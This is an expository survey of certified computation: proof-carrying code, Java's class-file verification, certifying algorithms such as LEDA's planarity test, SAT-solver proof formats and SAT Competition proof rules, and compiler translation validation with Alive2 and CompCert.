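In the 1998 tests, proofs were on average 2.5 times the size of the machine code, and the invariants and other notes added another 30 percent. In principle, proofs can be far larger. At each conditional jump, the generator processes the rest of the program twice, once for each branch. If the branches keep rejoining and splitting again, 20 jumps in a row can produce 2²⁰, or about a million, copies of the final conditions. The producer can prevent this by placing invariants between the jumps, even where there is no loop, so that the proof handles each stretch of code separately.

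Much of a proof's bulk is detail that the checker could work out. For example, a step showing that A implies B may spell out A and B in full even though both appear nearby. Necula devised a version of LF that leaves out such details when there is only one way to fill them in. Oracle-based checking, which he developed with Shree Rahul, also leaves out details that have several possible values. The checker lists the candidates, and the producer sends only the number of the right one. A choice among four candidates takes two bits, however long the candidates are. A wrong number can't make a false proof pass, because the checker still tests whatever it reconstructs.

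Small proofs mattered for code that people download. In the talk abstract *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software*, Necula (2001) describes a Java compiler as one of the major uses of proof-carrying code up to then. The compiler outputs optimized machine code together with a proof that the code handles data types correctly.

These savings make the checker more complicated, and everything in the checker belongs to the trusted base. The proof checker itself was never the largest part of that base. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, points out that the verification-condition generator in a commercial system from Cedilla Systems had 23,000 lines of C. If a bug made the generator omit a condition, an honest producer would prove the wrong formula, a faultless proof checker would confirm it, and the company would run an unsafe program. Optimization pressure would favor programs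 that exploit such a bug.

Appel's solution is to do without the generator. The trusted base instead contains a definition, in a general-purpose logic, of what each machine instruction does to the registers and memory. An instruction that would break the policy has no defined result. A program is safe if

for every state that it can reach, there is a next state.

The producer must prove this directly. If the proof uses a shortcut, such as a rule for reading an array or a method of computing verification conditions, the producer must also prove that shortcut as a theorem. Producers can therefore invent a new style of safety argument without asking the recipient to trust it first.

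Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, reduced the trusted base to 2,668 lines. They put it at 36,000 lines for SpecialJ, a Java system with conventional proof-carrying code, and at 50,000 to 200,000 for ordinary Java systems. An earlier investigation had found about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in the first web browsers that ran Java. At that rate, SpecialJ would have about twelve such bugs and the new checker about one. This estimate is rough, since short code that experts have written to be read probably has fewer bugs per line.

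To keep the checker simple, Appel and colleagues accepted larger proofs than oracle-based checking would need. They also avoided library functions, apart from one system call to read the program and proof and another to quit if the proof is invalid. They didn't have to describe every processor instruction, because the policy treats any instruction without a description as illegal. If a compiler uses such an instruction, the checker will reject the resulting program, so a gap in the description can't let an unsafe program through.

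Shrinking the checker left the specification as the larger part of the 2,668 lines that people must trust. The program that checks proofs takes up only 803 of them, and the other 1,865 define the logic, the processor and what "safe" means. As Appel and colleagues write, "An accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem," so a person has to read these definitions to know what an accepted proof shows.

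The approach demanded a lot of work from the producer. According to *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, the Princeton University project's own history, the team started in 1999 and had all the pieces together by 2005. They could then compile programs in one language, Standard ML, for one type of processor, with a proof that each program stays within its permitted memory.

### Java's type tables

A simpler version of the same idea is in everyday use in Java. A Java compiler translates a program into class files, which contain instructions for a virtual machine, a program that imitates a processor. A computer may download class files from a stranger, so its virtual machine verifies, among other things, that the instructions never use a value of the wrong type. For example, treating an ordinary number as the location of an object could give an attacker access to memory that the program shouldn't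 touch.

The original verifier inferred the types, although the compiler had already determined all of them when it produced the file. The verifier followed the instructions along every path, and where two paths met, it combined the type information for each variable. If this changed the results for earlier code, as it can in a loop, the verifier went through that code again, repeating until nothing changed.

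In the newer method, the compiler records them in a table. The virtual machine specification's *Chapter 4. The class File Format*, from Oracle, describes the table's entries, called stack map frames, which list the type of every variable and temporary value at particular points in the code. For the program that adds up an array, the frame at the top of the loop would record that s and t are whole numbers and a is an array of whole numbers. The verifier reads the code once, from start to finish. When it reaches a frame, it confirms that its current types fit the frame, then continues with the frame's types. At a jump, it confirms that the current types fit the frame at the destination. A frame at the top of a loop is thus an invariant that the verifier can check in a single pass.

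These certificates take the producer almost no extra work, because the compiler already has the information. They also prove much less than Necula and Lee's. A frame can record that a is an array and t is a whole number, but not that t is smaller than the array's length, so Java still has to check that while the program runs.

Many existing tools modify class files after compilation, for example to add code that times each part of the program. If a tool changed the instructions without updating the table, a valid file could fail the new check even though its instructions were still safe. The designers of Java decided whether to reject such files based on each file's version number.

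For files below version 50, the virtual machine infers the types as before. For version 50.0, it must check the table first but may fall back on inference if the check fails. For version 51 and later, it must reject a file whose table fails. Oracle's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, from the same specification, dates version 50 to Java 6 in December 2006 and version 51 to Java 7 in July 2011, so toolmakers had more than four years to adapt before the stricter format arrived.

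Oracle's specification calls the exception for version 50.0 a "pragmatic adjustment" and allows it "only for a limited time". According to the specification, the second check is likely to slow things down, and the delay signals to toolmakers that they should fix their tables. A virtual machine that uses the exception must try inference on every file whose table fails. The source code of a widely used Java virtual machine, in a copy hosted by Android, follows the same pattern, returning to the old verifier only if a setting allows it and the file's version is below a fixed limit.

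Java still failed closed under the exception, because the virtual machine rejected a file with a bad table unless it passed the old verifier. The exception reduced false rejections but required keeping a second, more complicated verifier in the trusted base. Version 51 allows those false rejections because the producer can easily avoid them by generating a correct table.

The old verifier is still in the trusted base, however. Whoever makes a class file also chooses its version number, and Java 26, released in March 2026, accepts every version from 45 to 70. An attacker who has found a bug in type inference can therefore reach it by labeling a file as version 49, although the file then can't use the format's newer features. OpenJDK (2022), the open-source project that develops Java, also proposed narrowing the exception for version 50.0, so that virtual machines would not fall back on inference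 when a table contains an invalid entry for an object that the program has created but not yet initialized.

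## Certifying algorithms, and solvers that must prove a negative answer

A proof-carrying program needs a proof that covers every input. Someone who wants the answer to a single question can ask just for evidence that that answer is right. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that supply such evidence with every output.

An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness w, which is the survey's usual term for a certificate. A checker reads all three and accepts only if w proves that y is a correct output for x. With W(x, y, w) for the checker's test and ψ(x, y) for "y is correct for x", the test must satisfy

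for every x, y and w: W(x, y, w) ⇒ ψ(x, y).

McConnell and colleagues also require the test to be easy to carry out and the implication to have a simple proof. This rules out some useless witnesses, such as a full record of the program's own run. A checker could easily confirm that the record is accurate, but the user would learn only that the program output y, and would still have to trust that the program is correct.

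### Witnesses for three simple problems

Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two teams so that no two children who quarrel are on the same team. In a graph of the class, each child is a vertex, and an edge joins each pair who quarrel. The split is possible if the vertices can be colored with two colors so that the ends of every edge differ. The witness for a yes answer is the coloring, and the witness for a no answer is a closed loop with an odd number of edges. Colors have to alternate along a loop, so if Ann quarrels with Ben, Ben with Cara, and Cara with Ann, Ann would have to be on both teams.

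A program can find either witness with almost no extra work. It colors one vertex red, its neighbors green, their uncolored neighbors red, and so on, recording which neighbor each vertex got its color from. When every vertex has a color, the program looks for an edge whose ends have the same color. If there is none, it outputs the coloring. Otherwise, it traces those records back from both ends of the edge until the two trails meet. Because the ends have the same color, the trails are both even in length or both odd, so together with the edge they make an odd loop.

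The second problem is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers a and b. Confirming that a proposed answer g divides both numbers is easy, but the checker also has to know that no larger number does. An extended version of Euclid's method supplies two whole numbers s and t such that

g = s·a + t·b.

Any number that divides both a and b also divides s·a + t·b, which is g, so it can't be larger than g. For 1,071 and 462, the method returns 21 with s = −3 and t = 7, and the checker confirms that −3,213 + 3,234 = 21. A faulty program might answer 7, which also divides both numbers, but it could not supply coefficients for that answer because 1,071s + 462t is a multiple of 21 for all integers s and t.

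The third problem is linear programming, which means finding the largest value of a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. Suppose a bakery earns 5 dollars on a cake and 4 on a pie. A cake takes 2 hours of oven time and a pie takes 1, and the bakery has 10 hours. Each takes a kilogram of flour, and the bakery has 7 kilograms. With c cakes and p pies, the problem is to

maximize 5c + 4p, subject to 2c + p ≤ 10, c + p ≤ 7, c ≥ 0 and p ≥ 0.

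A solver proposes 3 cakes and 4 pies, which earn 31 dollars and stay within both limits. To show that no plan earns more, it supplies a multiplier for each limit, here 1 and 3. Adding the oven limit to three times the flour limit gives

(2c + p) + 3(c + p) = 5c + 4p ≤ 10 + 21 = 31.

The multipliers solve a second linear program, the dual, whose optimal value is the lowest bound that the limits can establish in this way. A theorem guarantees that this bound equals the highest profit whenever there is one, so a suitable witness always exists. The user only needs to follow the addition and, as McConnell and colleagues stress, doesn't need to know the theorem.

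Linear programming solvers especially need such checks because many of them calculate with rounded numbers. In a lecture also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn (2014) lists a benchmark problem on which the commercial solver CPLEX fails. He also reports that version 4.2 of the mathematics program Mathematica returned 2 when asked for the smallest x that satisfies both x = 1 and x = 2. A checker that just substituted 2 into both equations would have rejected this answer.

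### How a wrong answer changed the LEDA library

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher developed LEDA, a widely used library of programs for problems about graphs and geometry. In 1991 the library gained a program that tests whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper without edges crossing. The method was well known and had a correctness proof, and the developers had tried the program on a few graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They took some days to find the bug.

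The program already produced a drawing whenever it declared a graph planar, but it gave no evidence for a negative answer, which is where it made its mistake. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should prove its answers in a way that its user can easily check, and they made this a design rule for the library. Mehlhorn says they were the first to do so for a large library, in 1995.

The planarity test needed a witness that a graph cannot be drawn without crossings. In the early 20th century, Kazimierz Kuratowski had proved that every non-planar graph contains one of two small patterns, possibly with extra vertices along the edges. One is five vertices that are all joined to each other, and the other is two groups of three vertices, with each vertex joined to all three in the other group. Neither pattern can be drawn without crossings, so pointing one out in a graph proves that the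 graph is non-planar.

Their first method for finding the pattern was simple but slow. The program removes each edge in turn and tests whether the remaining graph is still non-planar. If it isn't, the program puts the edge back. Once the program has tried every edge, only the pattern remains. This takes one planarity test per edge, so the running time grows with the square of the graph's size. Mehlhorn and Näher later developed a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size.

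They also made the positive answer easier to check. Looking for crossings in a drawing takes some care, so the program instead lists the edges around each vertex in order. The checker uses these lists to trace the boundary of each region and counts the regions. For a connected graph with n vertices, m edges and f regions, including the outside, the lists describe a drawing without crossings exactly when

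n + f = m + 2.

A triangle has three vertices, three edges and two regions, so both sides are 5.

The planarity program has about 900 lines, and its checkers have 130. A program for pairing up as many vertices as possible has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. Until 2011, Mehlhorn's reason for trusting the checkers was that they were simple. He and others later proved some of them correct with Isabelle, a program for writing and checking formal proofs.

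The running time that certification added varied by problem. It was negligible for two-coloring, but certifying planarity tests took 2 to 10 times as long. Certification was harder for testing whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two vertices. Methods that took time proportional to the graph's size had existed since 1973, but in 2010 the best certifying method took time proportional to the square of the number of vertices. On a graph with a million vertices, that difference could make certification impractical. However, the 1973 method gave no proof of its answers, and two researchers who implemented it found that it passed some graphs that should have failed and had to correct it.

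### A universal theorem with a large condition

McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms. They also prove that a deterministic program has a certifying counterpart that takes at most a constant factor longer, provided a formal proof is available that the original program halts with a correct output on every input.

The witness in their construction consists of the text of the program, a proof that the program is correct, and a record of its run on x. The checker verifies the proof, replays the run and confirms that it ends in y. If these checks succeed, y must be correct.

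The theorem is weaker than it appears. It assumes a proof that the program is correct, and people usually want a certifying algorithm because they lack such a proof. Nor does it guarantee that checking will be faster than computing, since the checker replays the entire run. McConnell and colleagues admit that the construction isn't practical, but they find it reassuring that a search for a certifying algorithm is never hopeless. That is modest comfort, because the theorem guarantees only a witness that nobody would want to use. Mehlhorn said in 2014 that he still believed the opposite should be true, but that he could prove the theorem for every formalization he tried.

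The result is weaker for programs that may assume something about their input. Binary search, for example, assumes that a list is sorted. To show that 50 isn't in the list, it can return two neighboring entries, say 48 and 53. This proves the answer only if the list is sorted, and checking that would take much longer than the search. For such programs, the theorem guarantees a certifying counterpart that may run forever on inputs that break the assumption.

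Some tasks have no certifying algorithm that always stops. One is to return the output of a program on a given input, with a promise that the program halts on that input. An ordinary algorithm can simply run the program. A certifying algorithm would also have to stop when the promise is false, which would in effect require solving the halting problem. A recipient that fails closed can handle this by setting a time limit.

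McConnell and his coauthors declined a suggestion from several colleagues to require witnesses that are as short and quick to check as certificates in NP, because only problems in both NP and coNP would then qualify. Certification has worked in practice for harder problems, including deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment.

### A proof that no assignment works

A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a formula made of clauses such as (x or y) and looks for values for its variables that make every clause true. SAT Competition's *Output Format* requires the solver to report SATISFIABLE, UNSATISFIABLE or, in any other case, UNKNOWN. The negative answer is often the important one. For example, an engineer can write a formula that describes an attack on a system, so that "unsatisfiable" means no such attack exists. Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that this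 answer alone gives the engineer nothing to inspect.

The remedy is a proof, and Philipp's example is the familiar formula with no satisfying assignment, with x and y in place of a and b:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A clausal proof is a list of further clauses, each of which follows from the earlier ones by a simple check. It ends with the empty clause, which nothing can make true. To check a new clause, the checker assumes that it is false and follows the consequences. Whenever all parts of an existing clause but one are false, the remaining part has to be true. If this leads to a clause whose parts are all false, the assumption was impossible and the new clause follows. Two steps are enough here:

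| Step | New clause | Hint | Why it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | If x is false, clause 1 makes y true, and then clause 2 is false |
| 6 | (empty) | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 makes y true, and then clause 4 is false |

Without the hints, the proof would contain only "x" and the empty clause, and the checker would have to find the relevant clauses itself. That is easy with four clauses, but a proof from a real solver can fill several gigabytes, and the checker has to search again at every step. DRAT, for years the standard proof format, omits the hints. It also has lines that delete clauses the proof no longer uses, and lines that add clauses which don't follow from the formula but can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

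LRAT is a version of DRAT that numbers the clauses and includes hints listing which ones to use at each step. The checker looks up those clauses in order without searching, so it can be small enough for people to prove it correct. A wrong hint can only cause the checker to reject a step.

The formats divide the work differently between solver and checker. SAT Competition (2013) compared proofs that spell out every inference with proofs that list only the new clauses. The detailed proofs were fast to check but could be huge, and it was hard to modify solvers to produce them. The shorter proofs could take too long to check. A later solution put another program between the solver and the final checker. In *SAT Competition 2020*, Froleyks, Heule and colleagues (2021) describe how DRAT-trim checked each DRAT proof and converted it to an LRAT proof, which the formally verified checker cake_lpr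 then confirmed. The difficult search therefore takes place in a program that nobody has to trust. Some solvers, such as CaDiCaL, now write LRAT proofs themselves.

### The competition's proof rule

The SAT Competition, which compares solvers on hundreds of formulas, shows what happens when a whole field has to supply proofs. The rules of SAT Competition (2011) put certified negative answers in a track separate from the main one. SAT Competition (2013) made proofs compulsory for ordinary single-processor solvers in its tracks for unsatisfiable formulas. It accepted several formats, but every participant chose a format that lists only new clauses. According to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014), the organizers therefore accepted only DRAT the next year. By 2020, solvers in the Main track had to supply proofs, and they still do.

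Before the rule, a solver that wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" could be caught only if another solver found a satisfying assignment. If the formula was too hard for every other solver, the false answer would have counted as a success, so the earlier rule was fail-open.

Under the proof rule, an answer counts only if the proof passes. Solvers have 5,000 seconds per formula, and the competition has typically allowed 45,000 seconds for checking. The score is the number of seconds taken, or 10,000 for an unsolved formula, and the lowest total wins. If the checker runs out of time, the formula counts as unsolved, so the solver gains nothing over answering UNKNOWN. The penalty for a bad proof has varied more. Balyo, Heule and colleagues (2023), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2023*, set out a change for the following year:

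| Outcome for an "unsatisfiable" answer | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker runs out of time | Unsolved | Unsolved | Unsolved |
| The answer is right but the proof is wrong | Solver moved to another track | Unsolved | Solver disqualified |
| The answer is wrong | Solver disqualified | Solver disqualified | Solver disqualified |

The current rules, in SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, still disqualify a solver for an incorrect proof.

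In several cases in the 2020 competition, cake_lpr ran out of resources, but the organizers still accepted the answer if DRAT-trim had approved the proof. DRAT-trim is not formally verified, and Philipp has since found a soundness defect in it.

Errors were common enough in 2020 to justify checking. Of 64 submissions, the organizers moved four to another track for invalid proofs and disqualified six for giving assignments that didn't satisfy the formula. Four years later, Heule, Iser and colleagues (2024), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2024*, found no wrong certificates. The entrants were different, so this doesn't measure the effect of the rule, but we would expect this result if developers had learned to test their solvers against the checkers.

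### Why symmetry breaking stayed out of SAT solvers

A rule that rejects anything without a checkable proof will probably discourage methods that are powerful but hard to certify. The best documented case is symmetry breaking. If a factory has ten identical machines, every schedule has 10! (3,628,800) versions that differ only in how the machines are numbered. A solver that doesn't account for this symmetry may rule out the same schedule repeatedly.

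A tiny formula shows how the method works and why it is hard to certify:

(x or y) and (not x or not y)

Swapping x and y leaves the formula unchanged. The formula has two solutions, one with only x true and one with only y true. Symmetry breaking adds the clause (not x or y), which leaves only the solution where y is true. The clause doesn't follow from the formula, since it excludes a solution, but it is harmless because swapping x and y turns the excluded solution into the remaining one.

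Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2025), in *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables*, explain why DRAT has trouble expressing that argument. DRAT can justify breaking one symmetry, but except in some special cases, nobody knows how to justify breaking the others after that, or whether it is possible. Anders and colleagues consider this a more important reason than running time that mainstream SAT solvers don't use symmetry breaking. Solvers for mixed integer programming and constraint programming use it by default, so it is evidently useful. They develop the alternative to DRAT, so they have an interest in this explanation, but the competition's results support it.

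The alternative is VeriPB, a format whose proofs consist of inequalities between sums of variables that are 0 or 1. The clause (x or not y), for example, becomes x + (1 − y) ≥ 1. *Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2022), by Bart Bogaerts and colleagues, gave VeriPB a rule that handles any number of symmetries. The proof first fixes an order on assignments, for example by reading the values of x and y as a binary number. The solution with only x true then has the number 2 (binary 10), and the one with only y true has the number 1 (binary 01). The proof shows that if a solution breaks the added clause, the swap produces another solution with a smaller number. With many symmetries, one swap may undo the effect of another, but each swap lowers the same number, so the process must end in a solution that satisfies all the added clauses.

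Their experiments give an idea of how many formulas solvers had been leaving unsolved because of the DRAT format. With symmetry breaking, the SAT solver Kissat solved 721 formulas, including 84 (about 12 percent) that it could solve only because of the added clauses. The VeriPB checker confirmed 81 of those 84 and 671 of the full 721, running out of time on 33 and out of memory on 17. Under a fail-closed rule, a solver would thus have regained most of the lost formulas, but about 7 percent of its answers would have been rejected.

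Something similar happened in the 2023 competition, the first to let entrants choose among several proof checkers. BreakID-Kissat, a solver with symmetry breaking and VeriPB proofs, finished near the bottom of the Main track. Balyo and colleagues calculated that it would have placed second if checker timeouts had counted as solved. They gave it a special prize and noted that the new checkers weren't mature yet. In 2024 BreakID-Kissat came second on satisfiable formulas, where a solver needs only an assignment, but did poorly on unsatisfiable ones. VeriPB checks timed out on 25 formulas that year, compared with one for GRAT and ten for DPR-trim, two other checkers.

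Part of the problem was how assignments were ordered. Reading an assignment to n variables as a binary number requires coefficients up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, so writing out a single inequality takes about n² bits, or roughly 12 megabytes for each symmetry with 10,000 variables. Anders and colleagues instead introduce extra variables that record whether two assignments agree up to a given position, so the size grows in proportion to n. In their tests, this made producing and checking the proofs orders of magnitude faster, although they thought checking could still improve.

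SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group in Karlsruhe, names a combination of the symmetry breaker Satsuma and Kissat as the July 2026 Main track winner, with 276 formulas solved. Solvers in that track must supply proofs, so this requirement no longer keeps symmetry breaking from winning.

Markus Anders, Cayden Codel and Marijn Heule describe a new version of Satsuma in *29th International Conference on Theory and Applications of Satisfiability Testing (SAT 2026)*, edited by Ignatiev and Szeider (2026). It adds only clauses with one or two literals, which lets it simplify the formula and look for more symmetries. Running it before the solver CaDiCaL improved the competition score by 22 percent on the 2025 formulas. Its proofs are also compact, while the older method often produced large ones. Its main purpose was to simplify formulas, but a fail-closed rule should favor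 it because it is both faster and easier to certify.

### Parity, counting and the freedom to skip proofs

The case that the proof rule held back other techniques is weaker. Parity reasoning works with statements about whether an odd or even number of variables is true. Suppose exactly one of x and y is true, exactly one of y and z, and exactly one of x and z. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, each pair has an odd sum, so the three sums add up to an odd number. But each variable appears twice, so the total must be even, a contradiction. Reasoning with clauses takes longer, because a parity statement about n variables needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses, or 524,288 for n = 20.

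A solver that adds parity statements directly needs either a proof format that allows this or a way to translate each addition into clauses. Paul Beame and Glenn Sun extended the format for Xorcle, a prototype presented at the same 2026 conference. Xorcle outperformed Kissat and CryptoMiniSat on selected problems stated in terms of parity. This shows that parity reasoning can help, but it does not show that the competition's rule was the reason solvers had gone without it. MiniSat+XorEngine, a 2023 entrant, came last in the Main track and would still have come last if checker timeouts had counted as solved.

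VeriPB is well suited to counting arguments. Suppose a formula encodes the claim that 11 pigeons fit into 10 holes with no two sharing. Banning sharing takes 55 clauses per hole, one for each pair of pigeons. A VeriPB proof can combine these into one inequality per hole, which limits the hole to at most one pigeon. Adding the ten inequalities shows that at most 10 places are taken, while adding the 11 statements that each pigeon has a place shows that at least 11 are. The competition results don't make clear how much solvers lost by lacking such proofs.

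The proof rule didn't limit solvers to the simplest reasoning. Balyo and colleagues observed that all the leading solvers for unsatisfiable formulas in 2023 went beyond resolution, the basic step that combines two clauses into one. DRAT can express some stronger techniques, and developers used them.

Solvers that skip proofs are a rough comparison group. In 2020 they could enter the No-Limits track, along with closed-source solvers and combinations of other teams' solvers. The top solvers in that track were the same as in the Main track, so skipping proofs gave no visible advantage that year. But few solvers entered specifically for No-Limits, and developers with a good new idea had good reason to aim for the Main track's prizes. By 2024, some No-Limits solvers were producing correct proofs anyway.

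The 2026 rules, in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, replaced this with an Experimental track for techniques "not yet supported by certificate generation". To win an award, an entry must outperform at least one of the Main track's top three solvers. Developers can therefore show that a new technique is worth certifying before anyone knows how to certify it, while the Main track can stay fail-closed. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition, for solvers that work with 0–1 inequalities, goes further and has separate 2026 tracks with and without certificates, according to the rules hosted by CRIL, a French laboratory.

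### What it costs to write and check the proofs

The most recent measurements are Philipp's, from November 2026. He used AI agents to write a fast LRAT checker and the proof that it is sound. On large proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes, the checker was as fast as the best unverified checker when using one processor thread, and took 38% as long when using eight. It was about eight times faster than cake_lpr in a comparison limited to proofs of up to 150 megabytes. Philipp ran the tests on a laptop that was also doing other work, so the figures are approximate, but they suggest that a verified checker no longer has to be slow.

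Philipp also measured the time overhead of producing proofs with clingo, a solver for a related kind of logic problem. He puts it at "about 1.16×" the solving time, which seems to mean that a run with proofs takes about 16 percent longer. In clingo's default configuration, 3,521 of 3,530 runs yielded a proof that both of his checkers accepted. The agents had tested the system on the same families of problems while developing it, so the rejection rate could be higher on other problems.

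For SAT solvers in general, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking a proof takes roughly as long as solving, and that checking LRAT proofs is much faster. Memory was more of a problem that year. The competition had moved to machines with 30 gigabytes instead of 128, and several runs crashed, some while checking big proofs. In the 2022 experiments with symmetry breaking, writing the proof for that step made the step take at most 32 percent longer on 99 percent of formulas.

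The burden of producing proofs is greater for solvers that run on many processors at once. The processors constantly exchange clauses, so a proof has to combine reasoning done on different processors. In 2020 the organizers didn't ask for proofs in the Parallel track, because nobody knew an efficient way to produce them. In 2024, a version of the solver Mallob that checks its reasoning as it runs came third in that track. It solved 345 formulas to the winner's 353 and ranked above the version of Mallob without such checks.

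The gap was wider in 2026. SAtRes, the group that develops Mallob, reports that its checked version performed "significantly weaker overall" than the version that won the Parallel track. The checked version used CaDiCaL instead of Kissat, so checking may account for only part of the difference. The group has also designed PalRUP, a format that lets many processors write a proof and check it in parallel.

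## Translation validation, and what happens after a rejection

A SAT solver works out the steps of its proof while solving the formula, so it mostly has to write them down. Getting a compiler to supply a proof is harder. LLVM, which compiles C, C++, Rust and other languages, has about 2.6 million lines of code and supplies no proof that its changes to a program are correct. Translation validation leaves the compiler unchanged. After each run, a separate program called a validator tries to confirm that the compiler's output is a correct translation of its input. The compiler is the producer and the validator is the checker, but the checker now does most of the work of finding a proof.

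Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman's *Translation Validation* (1998) proposed the technique as an alternative to proving a compiler correct once and for all. Developers have to redo such a proof after every change to the compiler, which tends to "freeze" its design. A validator examines only the compiler's input and output.

They tried the idea on a compiler that turns Signal, a language for systems that respond continuously to their inputs, into C. One of their programs reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads another number. The C version takes several steps for each step of the original, so the two programs' variables match only when the C version reaches a certain line of its main loop, which is where the validator compares them. If the validator can show that they always match there, it writes out a proof, and a very simple proof checker decides whether to accept it. The validator could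 work out automatically where to compare the programs and what to prove because all of the compiler's output has the same general layout.

### When an optimized program counts as correct

Compilers often change the meaning of code, but in allowed ways, as Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1*. For example, C often lets the compiler choose the order for evaluating the parts of an expression, so the original program may have several permitted results, and the compiled version needs to produce only one of them.

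The usual standard is refinement, which requires that anything the new program can do is something the original could have done. For a source program S and a compiled program C, Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, states it roughly as follows:

if S cannot go wrong, then for every behavior B: C can show B ⇒ S can show B.

"Going wrong" means performing an undefined operation, such as dividing by zero. The opening condition lets a compiler remove a division whose result is never used, even though the original program would fail if the divisor were zero.

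Refinement works in only one direction. In LLVM's internal language, for example, a program that never gave x a value may get a different number each time it reads x.

| Value of x | Possible results of x + x | Possible results of 2·x |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Never set | Any number | Any even number |

Replacing x + x with 2·x is a valid optimization, because every result of 2·x is also a possible result of x + x, but the reverse replacement is invalid. If x has no value, the program might read x as 3 the first time and 4 the second, so x + x would return 7, which 2·x never could. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss this error, since they normally give x a value.

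### Hints from the compiler

Much of a validator's work is finding out how the two programs correspond, and the compiler already has that information. Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, gives the example of a loop that fills an array. In simplified form, the original counts i up from 0 and writes g·i + 3 at position i. The optimized version avoids the multiplication by keeping the next value in a register r. It starts with r = 3 and adds g after each pass. The compiler could send the validator this hint:

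at the start of each pass, r = g·i + 3.

The hint is true at first, because g·0 + 3 = 3. If it is true at the start of a pass, both programs write the same number in that pass. By the end of the pass, i has grown by 1 and r by g, and since g·i + 3 + g = g·(i + 1) + 3, the hint is still true for the next pass. The hint works like the loop invariants of proof-carrying code, except that it relates two programs. Necula calls a set of such statements a simulation relation.

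The argument is also valid only if writes to the array leave g unchanged. This isn't guaranteed, because a C program can write past the end of an array. Many C compilers assume it anyway, and so does Necula's validator. Without that assumption, the validator would reject optimizations that compiler developers consider legitimate.

A wrong hint from the compiler can only lead to a rejection, as with the hints in LRAT proofs. Hints make the validator simpler, but somebody has to change the compiler to produce them. Under a proposal called credible compilation, the compiler supplies a complete proof with every translation, so the validator only has to check that proof.

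*Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) describes EquiVM, a system that produces machine-checked refinement proofs for small programs that run on a blockchain. It succeeded on every program its developers tried, without changes to the source code. With an earlier validator, people had to edit an operating-system kernel by hand and rewrite two of its functions to make it easy enough to check.

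### Undecided cases in GCC and LLVM

Necula's own validator compared the program before and after each pass of GCC, the GNU compiler, and used rules of thumb to guess the simulation relation without hints. The validator was 10,500 lines long and took about as much effort to write as a single compiler pass. Validating a pass took about four times as long as running it.

Necula tested the validator while GCC compiled its own source code and the Linux kernel. On GCC's code, the validator failed on only 0.01 percent of the conditions it had to prove for instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions, but on 3.5 percent for common subexpression elimination, which avoids calculating the same thing twice. A typical pass over that code produced about 1.6 million conditions, so 3.5 percent is roughly 56,000. For some optimizations, the validator wrongly rejected about one function in ten.

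The validator was a tool for testing compilers, so a person had to investigate every alarm. In one 100-line program, it caught a known GCC bug but also raised three false alarms. *Gauntlet* (2020), a paper on finding bugs in compilers for network equipment, argues that translation validation is unlikely to be chosen for routine testing of general-purpose compilers because it usually raises more false alarms than developers will tolerate.

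*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a validator for LLVM designed to raise no false alarms. An SMT solver searches for an input for which the optimized function can produce a result that the original can't. To keep the solver's formula finite, Alive2 covers only a fixed number of passes through each loop, so it misses errors that appear only in later passes. If it finds an apparent bug that depends on an LLVM feature it doesn't fully model, it reports the case as undecided.

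Alive2 found 121 refinement failures in LLVM's own tests. Of these, 43 involved values that the program had never set, as in the doubling example, and 15 came from bugs in Alive2 or tests designed to fail. Lopes and colleagues reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed by publication. Some failures came from unclear rules. Different parts of LLVM relied on conflicting interpretations of one instruction, so LLVM compiled programs incorrectly.

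They also ran Alive2 while LLVM compiled five applications, including the database SQLite and the compression program gzip. LLVM made about 24,400 changes to functions that Alive2 then examined. Added up over the five programs, the results were:

| Result | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed, within the loop limit | 5,364 | 22% |
| Refuted | 84 | 0.3% |
| Ran out of time | 5,472 | 22% |
| Ran out of memory | 462 | 2% |
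| Used an unsupported feature | 12,840 | 53% |

Raising the solver's time limit from one minute to five increased the number of confirmed changes by less than 5 percent. Supporting more of LLVM's features would have helped much more.

Alive2 is a tool for finding bugs, and an ordinary LLVM build is fail-open because it keeps its optimizations without waiting for a verdict. A fail-closed compiler with the same validator would have discarded about 78 percent of these changes, almost all of them without evidence of an error, and could still have let some errors through. When Lopes and colleagues tried Alive2 on 36 known LLVM bugs picked at random, it missed seven. One appeared only after about 65,000 passes through a loop, and five involved a simplified treatment of memory.

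### CompCert and its verified validators

CompCert is a C compiler for critical software, such as aircraft software. It comes with a machine-checked proof that whenever it produces code, the code behaves as the source program prescribes. As Leroy notes, the proof doesn't guarantee that the compiler produces any code, so developers test whether it does.

Proving an optimization correct for all programs can be hard, so Leroy describes another way to get the same guarantee. The optimization itself can be unverified as long as its validator has a proof that

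for every S and C: Validate(S, C) = true ⇒ C is a correct translation of S.

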